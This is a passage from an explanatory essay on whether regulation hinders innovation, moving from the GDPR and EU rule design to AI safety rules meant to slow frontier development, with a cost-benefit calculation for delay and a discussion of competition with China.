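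The timing supports Bradford's argument. Amazon and Google started in the 1990s, long before the GDPR took effect in 2018, so that law can't explain why they started in America. But regulation may still do some harm even if other causes matter more. Economists have found that European venture investment fell relative to America's after the GDPR, and Meyers and de Streel cite evidence that companies shifted from radical innovations to smaller improvements. Bradford also writes mostly about privacy, competition and online content, and her article predates the AI Act, so it doesn't measure the effects of AI safety rules.

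Meyers and de Streel think the effect depends on how a rule is designed. Europe's common standard for mobile phones helped Nokia and Ericsson become world leaders in network equipment, but the GDPR did not produce the thriving privacy-technology industry that lawmakers wanted. There is reasonable evidence that environmental rules can prompt new inventions, but the claim that they make companies more productive overall is more controversial. Meyers and de Streel recommend that rules set demanding goals and let companies choose how to meet them. They also warn that a very weak rule can cost money without changing what anyone does.

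### When slowing down is the aim

A safety rule may be meant to slow development, whereas any delay from a copyright rule is a side effect of protecting authors and publishers. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) calls for developers to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. The AI Futures Project has proposed delaying superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Häggström (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* that a 14-day wait is hopelessly inadequate and that developers should stop altogether.

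If a safety rule is meant to delay AI development, showing that it does so is not enough reason to reject it. We also have to compare the cost of the delay with the harm it prevents. Suppose a four-month delay would cost a country $100 billion in postponed benefits, and an AI catastrophe would cost it $50 trillion. The delay is worthwhile if it reduces the probability of catastrophe by more than 0.2 percentage points ($100 billion ÷ $50 trillion). Nobody can estimate that reduction with much confidence, and it depends on whether developers use the extra time to make their models safer.

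The size of the reduction also depends on other countries. If a rival does not slow down, a national delay may change who builds a dangerous system first without making anyone safer. This is the fear behind Leavy (2026), *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*. Amodei shares part of this fear, and he rejects a complete pause partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. But he still thinks developers should slow down, and he wants the United States to seek an agreement with China on AI safety while keeping its chip export controls.
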